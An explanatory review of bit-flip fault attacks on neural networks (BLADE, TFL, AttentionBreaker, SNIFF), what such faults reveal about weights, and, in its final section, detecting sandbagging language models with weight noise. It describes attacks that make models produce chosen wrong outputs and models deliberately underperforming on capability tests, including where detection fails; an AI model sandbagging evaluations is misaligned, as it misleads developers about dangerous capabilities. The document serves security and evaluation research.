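### What the gradients and the fluency penalty contribute

BLADE's gradients predict how much a flip will change the probability of the words in the current caption. They don't distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording. BLADE accounts for meaning only afterwards, when it tries out candidate flips and compares the new captions with the human-written one.

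This matters for the hypothesis because the random baseline had no such trials. BLADE could test about 1,000 alterations, up to 100 in each of ten rounds, and keep the best. On the larger BLIP-2, it took 321 seconds per image, while random flipping took six. Some of BLADE's advantage may therefore come from trial and error rather than from the gradients. To isolate the gradients' contribution, an experimenter could draw the 100 candidates at random and keep the rest of the search unchanged. The experiment does show that most of the captions BLADE produces are fluent, and that a search guided by gradients changes captions more often than unselected random flips do, except with BLIP-base on COCO, where random flips changed 69% of captions and BLADE changed 66%.

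The fluency penalty seems to have very little effect. With λ at 0.005, doubling the perplexity lowers *J* by only 0.0035, and even a thousandfold increase lowers it by 0.035. When Haider and colleagues varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.5 on BLIP-base in the supplement, the average syntax rating stayed between 95.1 and 97.1 and the score between 14.7 and 17.4, with no clear trend. Random flips, which have no fluency penalty, also left the syntax rating at about 97 in the main Flickr8k test. Flips of this kind in these two layers apparently leave captions fluent with or without the penalty.

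The supplement also extends the attack to other layers of BLIP-base. When BLADE could flip bits in any linear layer, the share of changed captions rose from 66% to 86% and the average score from 16.1 to 20.2. The captions became less similar in form to the originals, and the time per image rose from 77 to 465 seconds. Haider and colleagues conclude that attacking the entire model works less well than attacking only the linear layers. But their scores for the entire model are identical to those another table gives for random flips. With that table's BLADE scores, the average for the entire model is 19.9, practically the same as the 20.2 for the linear layers.

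Progressive bit search, which ignores meaning and fluency, did better than BLADE when both could attack all of BLIP-base with very few flips. It scored 28.99 with one flip and 30.75 with two, compared with 19.71 and 18.84 for BLADE. By 40 flips, progressive bit search had broken the captions so badly that it scored zero. The one-flip and two-flip results contradict the claim by Haider and colleagues that their analysis gives an upper bound on the semantic damage faults could cause, because progressive bit search did more damage by their own measure.

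They also tried BLADE on GIT-base, a captioning model with a different design, where it averaged 19.9. They take this as evidence that the attack carries over to other designs. Without scores for random flips on the same model, it is hard to tell how much of the 19.9 comes from choosing the bits well.

### Drift under random faults

Some later studies found fluent but wrong output without searching for particular bits to flip. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random weight bits in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters while the models solved mathematics and programming problems. They sorted the corrupted answers into four types: meaningless tokens, a mixture of languages, grammatical text with faulty reasoning, and answers that stop too early.

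At low bit error rates, most corrupted answers were grammatical but wrong. As the rate rose, the mathematics answers began to mix languages or break off, and finally became meaningless tokens. In the programming tasks, faulty reasoning was the main error up to a rate of 10^−9, and above that rate all the corrupted answers were meaningless tokens.

Results at the lowest rates are hard to interpret. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 1.28 × 10^11 bits, so a rate of 10^−12 produces an average of 0.13 flips. About seven runs in eight would have no flipped bits, and wrong answers in those runs are errors the model makes without faults. At 10^−10, the average is 13 flips, so the same pattern is better evidence of drift caused by faults.

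Random faults also change the content of generated videos. In experiments by Coalson and colleagues, scores for semantic correctness, such as whether the right objects and actions appear, fell by 1.1% to 8.8%, while scores for visual quality fell by 0.2% to 2.5%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the two scores combine different measurements, but the researchers' own inspection also found altered content more often than severe distortion. Of the videos generated with damaged weights, 28% had changed substantially, 17% with altered content and 11% with severe distortion. Coalson and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could cause a particular change on purpose.

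Fluency penalties in bit searches predate BLADE. *SilentStriker* (2025), which appeared three months earlier, looks for flips that make a language model answer wrongly in natural-sounding text. It adds perplexity to the quantity that the search minimises, whereas earlier attacks tried to maximise it. BLADE's novelty is applying the idea to image captions.

### One bit across many images

BLADE chooses new bits for every image and restores the model before the next one. The flips that turned "two people" into "a man" might do the same for other pictures of two people, change the captions of pictures of dogs or kitchens, or have no effect on other images. Haider and colleagues recorded which bits they flipped, so it would be possible to replay each image's flips on the other 99 images. They don't report doing this, so they don't link any bit to a single concept, such as number.

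The answer also matters to an attacker, because a flip in a deployed model stays in place for every image that users submit. For language models, *TFL* (2026) searches for flips that produce chosen outputs for selected prompts, and the search also scores how well the model still handles unrelated inputs. The paper reports that tens of flips, and sometimes only a handful, are enough, and that they damage other tasks much less than earlier attacks did.

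When Wang and colleagues tested fixed flips on many inputs, the most damaging ones had broad effects. After 60 of the 64 flips that AttentionBreaker chose in Llama-2-7B, at least 90% of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were something other than A, B, C or D. None of the selectors they tested searched for flips that change meaning, so bits with subtler effects may exist, but the results give no sign of flips that affect only one topic.

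Haider and colleagues also propose using their results for defence, for example by protecting the regions where BLADE finds sensitive bits, but they did not test this by attacking a protected captioning model. Gao and colleagues tested selective protection on their robot models. In one of them, protecting 3.1% of the weights kept the success rate at 60% under 100 chosen flips. Protecting 5.3% raised the number of flips needed to break the model from 3 to 100, in a test on recorded data rather than a moving robot.

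## From sensitivity to meaning: what a fault can explain about weights

Suppose a bit flip changes a caption from "two people sitting on a bench" to "a man sitting on a bench", as some of BLADE's flips did. It is tempting to conclude that the flipped weight encodes the number of people. The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Flipping a bit of this weight changes meaning M, here the number of people.
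2. If altering a weight changes M, the weight takes part in producing M.
3. If a weight takes part in producing M, it encodes M.

An activation can encode number in a simple sense, by being high for pictures of two people and low for pictures of one. A weight has the same value for every picture, so it can at most encode a link, such as how strongly evidence of two people raises the score of the word "two". To encode number in this sense, the weight has to serve as such a link across many pictures and have little other effect.

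### When a flip shows that a weight takes part

An experiment can show that a flip changes a caption's meaning only if the same procedure without the flip leaves the caption unchanged and the judge can tell a change of meaning from a rewording.

It is less obvious whether the weight takes part, because a flip can give a weight a role it never had. Removing an INT8 weight of zero would change no output. Flipping its sign bit turns 00000000 into 10000000, or −128. With a scale of 0.004, the weight becomes −0.512, and an activation of 4.0 then lowers a score by 2.048. The flip shows that a connection exists there, but the network wasn't using it.

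To rule this out, the experimenter can also set the weight to zero and check that the score for M changes. In the cat classifier, the weight of 0.02 passes this test, though it supplied only 0.08 of a score of 2.10.

With these conditions, the first two premises are reasonable. The step from taking part to encoding is much weaker.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of reasoning on a machine that engineers fully understand: the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in nearly identical form, an early Atari game console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors, which act as switches, to test whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how the chip works. One such method is the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does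 from what an animal can no longer do after that part is damaged.

The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For each transistor in turn, Jonas and Kording forced the input high, which left the transistor permanently on, and started each game. They counted a failure to draw the first frame as a loss of function.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
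|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as the argument above would, that the 186 transistors whose failure stopped a single game encode that game. They explain that the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that any game can use.

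A general-purpose part can look specific to one game. Suppose a stuck transistor makes an 8-bit adder lose the carry into its highest place. The chip still calculates 100 + 20 = 120 correctly, because this sum doesn't need that carry, but it gives 22 instead of 150 for 100 + 50. If only Donkey Kong does an addition that needs the carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails, and the fault stays dormant in the other games.

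The design also made specific transistors easy to find. A transistor stops counting as specific once a second game fails, so testing a fourth game could have removed some of the 186 from the list, though it might also have added others specific to the new game. With a single game, every damaging transistor would have looked specific. Likewise, if a search picks new bits for each image and never tries them on other images, every damaging bit will look specific to its image.

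Jonas and Kording counted a lesion as harmless if it ruined a game only after the first frame. They also forced transistors on, which is closer to a stuck fault than to removal, although they describe the transistors as removed. Holding the same transistors off might have produced a different list.

Measuring activity instead of causing damage didn't solve the problem. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them is directly involved in setting that brightness. The relationship probably arose because what the screen shows and how the chip is used both vary with the stage of the game.

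"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the experimenters could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. If the chip did only one arithmetic operation, a lesion that spoiled the answer would reveal something about that operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the experimenters could then have looked for them.

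Training might produce more specialised parts in a network than an engineer designs into a chip, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. But their result shows that inferring what a part means from the effects of damaging it can fail, even when the experimenter can lesion every part and observe everything.

### Weights that serve many meanings

In a neural network, the closest equivalent of the adder is a number that many computations share, such as a scale factor. For example, a captioning model might score each word by multiplying the evidence from the image by a shared scale, then adding a score for how common the word is. A fault could reduce the scale from 1 to 0.5.

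| Picture | Word | Image evidence | Commonness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | "two" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Two people | "a" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A zebra | "zebra" | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A zebra | "horse" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.95 |

The fault changes the number of people in one caption and the species of animal in the other. An experimenter who tested only pictures of groups might call the scale a "number" weight, when it actually balances what is in the picture against what captions usually contain.

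Some ordinary weights also matter to nearly everything a language model does. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) examines single weights that earlier work had identified as critical. Setting them to zero confirmed that they were critical in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the OLMo language model. But this result does not hold for every model, and a large weight isn't necessarily critical. In two models, zeroing the largest weights had no effect on any of three measures. The paper attributes the phenomenon to each model family's pattern of unusually large activations, the same factor that made some flips so harmful in OPT-125M. A weight whose loss damages all of a model's text doesn't encode any particular part of that text.

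A weight can also serve several specific computations at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simpler pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern of incoming activations and produces one pattern of outgoing ones. The weight that connects input *j* to output *i* is, apart from a small remainder, a sum over the pieces:

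*w*ᵢⱼ ≈ *u*₁ᵢ*v*₁ⱼ + *u*₂ᵢ*v*₂ⱼ + *u*₃ᵢ*v*₃ⱼ + …

For each piece, *v* is the incoming pattern and *u* is the outgoing one. A weight of 0.02 might be the sum of 0.30 from a piece that deals with number, −0.25 from one for animals and −0.03 from one for colour. If a flip turns the 0.02 into −0.492, the damage can't be attributed to any one piece.

The pieces are also much larger than a weight. The larger matrices in this 67-million-parameter model connect 768 values with 3,072, so a single piece can spread across 2.36 million weights, and a bit flip alters only one of them. If the network's computations are organised in such pieces, a single weight is too small to have a meaning of its own.

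### Damage that a backup path hides

A weight may be important even if a flip changes nothing, because another part of the network can take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Some were attention layers, which move information between words.

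The direct effect of disabling a layer is the change in the score of the model's preferred next word when everything else in the model stays fixed. The total effect is the change when later layers can react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is unexpected because damage usually spreads. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less after the damage. In the middle of the network, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost score.

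McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy circuit. A main path passes on its input, and a backup adds nothing while the main path works but passes on the same input when the main path fails. For an input of 5, the output is 5 + 0 = 5. Setting the main path to zero gives 0 + 5 = 5, so ablation makes the main path look useless. A fault that changes the main path's value to −123 gives −123 + 5 = −118, because the backup replaces the missing signal but doesn't remove the false one. In this circuit, the fault reveals a role that ablation misses, but not what the main path's signal means.

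Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller parts. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and they disabled single heads. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in experiments on several families of models with ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the correct word scored higher without the head.

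Other heads don't have to react for this to happen. Before a language model computes its scores, it divides its running list of numbers by a factor *S*, which is proportional to the list's overall size. Disabling a head tends to shrink the list, so the factor drops to a smaller *S*′ and everything else counts for more:

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

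If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without the 2% change in the factor, it would have changed by −0.5, so the factor offsets more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this factor.

Because of the same division, a very large flip can wreck unrelated meanings. If a flip makes the list ten times larger, every other contribution shrinks to a tenth, so a lead of 3 that the rest of the network gave the correct word becomes 0.3. The network can then output the word whose score the damaged value raises most, for almost any input. This is one possible reason some flips make a single output dominate, and in such cases the change in meaning has little to do with what the weight normally did.

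### Changing a fact and finding where the model stores it

A flip is a crude edit to a model, and research on more precise edits has tested whether a successful edit shows where a model stores information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two experiments on each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly.

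One experiment, called causal tracing, looks for where the information is. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After the experimenters added random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then put the undisturbed activations back at one place in the network and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

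tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise).

A value near 1 suggests that the restored activations carry the fact. The other experiment used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a false answer. Hase and colleagues tried the edit at nine layers.

The size of a layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well edits worked there, although edits should have worked best at layers with a large effect if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

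ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the tracing effect had little variation to explain. But that high success rate supports the same conclusion, because it means an editor can replace a fact at almost any depth. Results with other editing methods and models were similar. Hase and colleagues also tested a version of the editing task made as similar to tracing as possible, with the noise present and the correct answer as the goal. The tracing effect was then somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

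Finding a weight that can change "two people" to "a man" is weak evidence that the model stores the number of people in that weight, because there may be thousands of other places where a change would do the same.

### Bit flips beside other interventions

Researchers who study how networks work internally usually intervene on parts larger than a single weight. In activation patching, they replace a part's output with its output on another input. When the other input is unrelated, this is also a form of ablation, called resample ablation.

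| Intervention | Size of the change | How natural the resulting state is | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | Set by the format and bit, from negligible to enormous | The weight may take a value that training would never produce | One weight, for every input |
| Zero ablation | The part's whole output | An output of exactly zero may never occur normally | Usually a head or layer |
| Mean ablation | The difference from the part's average output | Typical in size, but the average may not match any real output | Usually a head or layer |
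| Activation patching | The difference between two real outputs | Each output is real, but the combination may be new | Usually a head or layer, for one input |
| Weight decomposition | Removal of all or some of a piece | The network keeps its architecture, but has weights it never trained with | A pattern spread over many weights |

Naturalness matters because a network can react to the strangeness of a state as well as to the missing information. Rushing and Nanda compared three kinds of ablation on one head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the words where the head contributed most. Because the network divides its state by the state's overall size, the other contributions were amplified for 90.66% of these words with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero-ablating a helpful contribution could even raise the correct word's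 score. A bit flip can produce a far stranger state than these ablations do.

Weight decomposition has a stricter test of what a part does. For each input, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues labels a few pieces of the weights as important. It must be possible to remove the rest, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Testing only the removal of all of them at once could miss important pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the score by 3, so both are important. Testing only single flips can lead to the opposite mistake, because two weights that can each make up for a fault in the other can both look harmless.

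The decomposition found 9,972 pieces in use across the model, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. But it doesn't fully pass its own test. When a search looked for the most damaging supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, the divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust to such removals an explanation needs to be. The pieces are a better candidate for a unit of meaning than single weights, but nobody has shown that they are the right unit or that the method works on large models.

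### Relevance scores and injected faults

Some researchers go in the other direction and use explanations to decide which weights to fault or protect. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output score among the parts that contributed to it. It starts from the output and works backwards. Neuron *j* passes to neuron *i* in the layer before it the relevance

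*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of *i* times the connecting weight, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of all such products entering *j*. In the cat classifier, the weight of 0.02 supplied 0.08 of the score of 2.10, so its relevance is (0.08 / 2.10) × 2.10 = 0.08.

Soroush and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet on handwritten digits and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell most when they injected faults into the weights with the highest relevance, less when they chose the largest weights, and least when they chose at random. They then stored three copies of the most relevant 1% of weights and took a majority vote. With this protection, AlexNet lost at most 2% accuracy under faults. When they protected the largest 1% instead, its accuracy fell below 30%.

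The agreement between relevance and damage is partly built into the experiment. The published algorithm flips bit 29 of a 32-bit floating-point weight, counting from zero, which is the second-highest exponent bit. That bit is 1 in any weight with a magnitude between 2^−63 and 2, and flipping it divides the weight by 2^64. If the experiments followed the algorithm, nearly all the faults effectively set weights to zero. Relevance estimates how much a weight contributes, and zeroing the weight removes that contribution, as in the cat example, where relevance and damage are both 0.08.

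The damage from other bit flips need not match the weight's relevance. An INT8 weight of zero has no relevance, but flipping its sign bit does exactly as much damage as flipping the sign bit of a 0.02 weight in the same position.

The protection result has a similar weakness. The algorithm injects faults only into the most relevant 1% of weights, the same ones that have spare copies. A fairer test would spread faults over the whole network and compare the methods using the same amount of memory.

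Even perfect agreement between relevance and damage would be evidence only that both methods find weights that matter for correct answers. Soroush and colleagues measured accuracy and loss, so a weight that helps with all ten classes could rank above one that distinguishes cats from dogs. Such a ranking is sensible for deciding which weights to protect, but it doesn't identify what a weight encodes.

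A fault can even reveal a weight's exact value without revealing its meaning. In *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020), an attacker flips signs in a network's last layer and calculates the weights from the changes in the output. In the cat classifier, reversing the weight's sign lowers the score by 0.16. An attacker who knows that the activation is 4.0 can calculate the weight as 0.16 / (2 × 4.0) = 0.02, but still does not know which feature of the photograph produced the activation.

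### Controls for a claim about encoding

To support the claim that a weight encodes number, an experimenter would first have to keep the same bit flipped across many pictures. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining each input separately isn't enough, because one could invent a different set of weights for every input, each giving the right output for that input alone. Together these sets would reproduce all the outputs, but they would amount to a lookup table, with no information about how the network works. A list of different damaging bits for each image has the same problem.

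The pictures have to include many where number should not matter. One simple measure of selectivity is

the share of captions in which the number changes − the share in which anything else changes.

If a flip changes the number in 40% of captions and something else in 38%, it mostly causes general damage. Hase and colleagues use a similar pair of checks for edited facts. An edit that moves Paris to another country should also change the answer to a paraphrase such as "Paris is situated in", but it should leave Marseille in France. In captions, a paraphrase of "two people" would be "a pair of people" or "a couple". If a flip suppresses the word "two" but the model still writes "a pair of people", the weight affects the word and not the concept of number.

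Random flips are a fair comparison only if they are as large as the chosen flip. Flipping a random bit of an INT8 weight changes it by about 32 steps on average, a quarter of the change from flipping the sign bit. The activations also have to match, because a larger activation amplifies the same weight change. It is therefore best to match flips by how much they change the layer's output. If flips in other weights that change this output equally also change the number of people, the chosen weight is not special.

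One way to test what a weight does is to change it in opposite directions. If the weight controls how strongly evidence of two people raises the score of "two", increasing it should make "two" appear too often in captions, and decreasing it should make "two" appear too rarely. If both changes turn "two people" into "a man", the more likely explanation is that any change to that weight disrupts the caption. Bit flips are poorly suited to this test because no two single flips of an integer are equal and opposite. For example, one flip can change the integer 5, or 00000101, by −1, +2, −4, +8, +16, +32, +64 or −128. An experimenter working in software can add and subtract 64 instead, so bit flips offer no advantage there.

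Another way to test the claim is to disturb the evidence about number elsewhere, for example by adding noise to the image, and then restore the normal output of the part in question. If the correct number returns and other lost details don't, that part carries information about number. This is more informative than putting the original bit back, which only confirms that the flip caused the change. One weight contributes so little that the test would probably need a larger group of weights.

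Finally, the experimenter has to predict what the flip will do to pictures that weren't used to choose it. Suppose half of 100 test pictures show groups of people, and a flip changes ten captions at random. The chance that all ten belong to pictures of groups is about 1 in 1,700, so a search through 5,000 such flips would find about three that looked perfectly selective by luck. On 100 new pictures, each of these would again have only a 1 in 1,700 chance of looking so selective.

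Bushnaq and colleagues made a prediction of this kind with one of their pieces, which was active where their model was about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". They edited the piece's outgoing pattern by hand to favour the letter "o", and the model became more likely to write ":o". They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that learns a small adjustment to the weights from examples. With 10 examples, LoRA caused more unwanted changes than the manual edit across the whole dataset, but fewer in the text around the emoticons. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted entirely to emoticons.

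## Concealed ability: weight noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Damage to a network's weights normally lowers its test scores. But a language model may deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If random damage raises such a model's score, it may have disrupted the underperformance more than the ability. Detecting sandbagging matters in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because a developer who underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards.

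*Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, a 2024 workshop poster by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, suggests that strategic underperformance makes a model's behaviour more complex and is therefore less stable. A calculation shows how this instability could raise a score. Suppose a model can answer a fraction *a* of four-option questions and deliberately gets a fraction *s* of those wrong. Its accuracy is *a* × (1 − *s*).

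| Noise | *a* | *s* | Accuracy when sandbagging | Accuracy of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| Moderate | 70% | 30% | 49% | 70% |
| Heavy enough to leave only guessing | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The hypothesis is that *s* falls faster than *a*. The last row also shows a weakness of the test, because the sandbagging model's score rises from 20% to 25% even though the noise has destroyed all of its ability.

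### How the noise differs from a bit flip

The noise is Gaussian, which means that the experimenter changes each weight *w* to

*w*′ = *w* + σ × *z*,

where *z* is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise level σ sets the typical size of the change. As a fault model, this is a small persistent fault in every weight at once.

In the earlier INT8 example, flipping the sign bit changed a weight of 0.02 by 0.512. Noise with σ = 0.001 would typically change the same weight by about 0.001, and the largest change among 7 billion weights would be only about 0.006. But the combined change to all the weights has a Euclidean length of 0.001 × √(7 × 10^9), or about 84, which is about 160 times the length of the single flip.

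A bit flip alters one output of a layer, while noise alters all of them. If 4,096 activations of size 1 enter the layer, adding noise with standard deviation σ to each weight shifts each output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 64σ, which is 0.064 at σ = 0.001 and 0.64 at σ = 0.01. The experimenter can therefore increase the damage gradually by raising σ, whereas bit flips allow only a few fixed changes. The weights have to be in floating point, since rounding back to INT8 with a scale of 0.004 would erase most changes as small as 0.001.

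### The original experiment

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, first posted in December 2024, raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated this with five noise vectors, so each model took a test about 500 times with noise. They did the same with models that had no instruction to underperform. Their summary measure is the improvement ratio:

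improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

The tests included multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), science and hazardous knowledge (WMDP), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Ordinary models got worse as the noise grew, while models prompted to sandbag often improved. A single trial, one complete sweep through the noise levels, revealed the sandbagging in 61% to 100% of cases. If trials were independent, the chance of missing it in all five trials would be less than 1% even at the lowest detection rate (0.39^5).

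Tice and colleagues also tested password-locked models, which developers train to answer badly unless a password appears in the prompt. Noise recovered part of the locked ability. These models are a harder test than models prompted to underperform, because the underperformance is in the weights and there is no instruction for the noise to disrupt. In another setting, Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, underperformed without being told to, and noise restored its full performance.

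Some of the ratios need careful interpretation. Phi-3-medium reached 10.286 in one test. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, it must have scored below 10% without noise, far less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A rise from 7% to 72% would give this ratio, but so would a rise from 2.4% to 25%, which a model could reach by guessing. A score that far below chance is suspicious even without the noise test, because a model that gives valid answers must know many of the right ones to avoid them so consistently. The test is more useful when a model's score could pass for that of a weaker model that isn't underperforming deliberately.

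### Chance and the choice of the best noise level

The improvement ratio uses the highest of many scores, so it can exceed 1 by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at every noise level and the test has 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of five percentage points. If the scores at 100 noise levels varied independently, the highest would average about 62.5%, a ratio of 1.25. Real scores are less independent because every level uses the same questions and neighbouring levels may change few answers. The inflation is therefore probably smaller.

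Running the same sweep on an ordinary model is a partial control, since it allows the same number of chances for a lucky score. But the ordinary model usually starts with a higher score, and luck inflates the ratio more when the starting score is low. In the same example with a true accuracy of 10%, the expected ratio is 1.75. A better control is a genuinely weak model that scores about the same as the model being tested. The experimenter can also choose the noise level using half the questions and measure the rise on the other half, where a rise due to luck should mostly disappear.

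*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for such a comparison. The ordinary model's accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning questions stayed between 88% and 90% under weak noise and then collapsed as the noise grew, with almost no intermediate scores. A large, repeatable rise in accuracy would stand out against this pattern.

### Instructions and answer format

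Noise might also make a model worse at following instructions in general. If the model had been told to answer badly, this would raise its score even if the noise had no specific effect on sandbagging. To check, an experimenter could add a harmless instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and see whether the model stops obeying it at the same noise level. Password-locked models avoid this problem. Tice and colleagues also controlled for prompt length, which can differ between the two conditions.

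A third possibility is that noise changes the form of the answers. On GSM8K, the normal and sandbagging prompts of Tice and colleagues asked for different answer formats, so the comparison mixes the effect of the format with that of the instruction to underperform. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication from an AI safety training programme, used the same format in both prompts. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 350 GSM8K questions with ten noise vectors and five noise levels. For some vectors, noise clearly raised the accuracy of the sandbagging model. In one odd pattern, a small amount of a noise vector made the model worse, but a larger amount of the same vector made it better.

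This model most often underperformed by skipping its reasoning and guessing, although the prompt told it to reason step by step. Its accuracy was strongly correlated with how often it reasoned, so noise may have helped mainly by restoring the reasoning. The improvement still reveals an ability the original score missed, but a model that skipped its reasoning for a reason other than deliberate underperformance could improve in the same way.

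One control is to hold constant whether the model reasons before answering. In *Fuzzing LLMs Sometimes Makes Them Reveal Their Secrets*, Roger (2025) told Qwen2.5-7B to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes, and added noise to its activations instead of its weights. When he started the model's answer so that it had no room to reason, noise clearly increased the share of correct answers, so restored reasoning can't explain every rise in accuracy. When the model could reason, it often ignored the instruction to make mistakes even without noise, and noise helped only moderately.

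On multiple-choice tests, the format problem can be a preference for one letter. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models prompted to sandbag can favour certain answer positions. Gan and colleagues found a similar preference in models trained to reach chosen low scores. In the most extreme case, 97% of the new errors were the same letter. For one model, subtracting a nearly constant amount from the scores of the answer letters raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%. Across their tests, this correction recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy. Noise that happened to weaken the preference could therefore reveal a good deal of real knowledge.

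But noise could also replace a preference for one answer letter with a preference for another. If the correct answer is D on 15% of the questions and A on 40%, a model that switches from always answering D to always answering A improves its score by a factor of 2.7 without using any knowledge. Placing the correct answer equally often at each letter prevents this, because always choosing the same letter then scores 25%, whichever letter it is. Experimenters should also report how often the model chooses each letter and how many of its answers are valid.

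### Failures on trained models

Roger found much weaker effects on a password-locked mathematics model. He tested it on 32 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and let it reason at length. When the model always chose its most likely next token, noise produced no improvement. When it sampled tokens at random, the best of 100 noise vectors helped slightly, though part of that gain could come from selecting the best result. Roger then tried training the model on the successful answers it gave under noise, but this never really worked better than training without noise.

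The model probably had the ability, since another researcher reports in a comment on the post that adding a trained vector to the activations of a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B raised its MATH score from 3% to 23%. Noise may have worked less well here partly because a long solution has to stay correct at every step despite the noise, whereas a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter.

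The largest of these follow-ups is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, though some had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could train the models.

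The blue team did not use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They used low-rank noise, which changes the weights in a limited number of random directions, and first confirmed that it typically doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag. On Cedar and Oak, the average improvement ratio was 1.094 for tasks with sandbagging and 1.038 for tasks without it. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018) but smaller than the spreads, which were 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a threshold halfway between the averages would miss about 40% of sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

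The average ratio is below 2 partly because there was limited room to improve. Cedar scored 75% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, without the password and 90% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.20. But full recovery on Intercode CTF would give 1.87 for Cedar and 1.46 for Oak, so the average is also low because noise didn't recover all of the concealed ability. Cedar's ratio on BIG-Bench Hard reached 1.25, which would mean a score of 94%. This is higher than its score with the password, which suggests that picking the highest score inflated the ratio somewhat.

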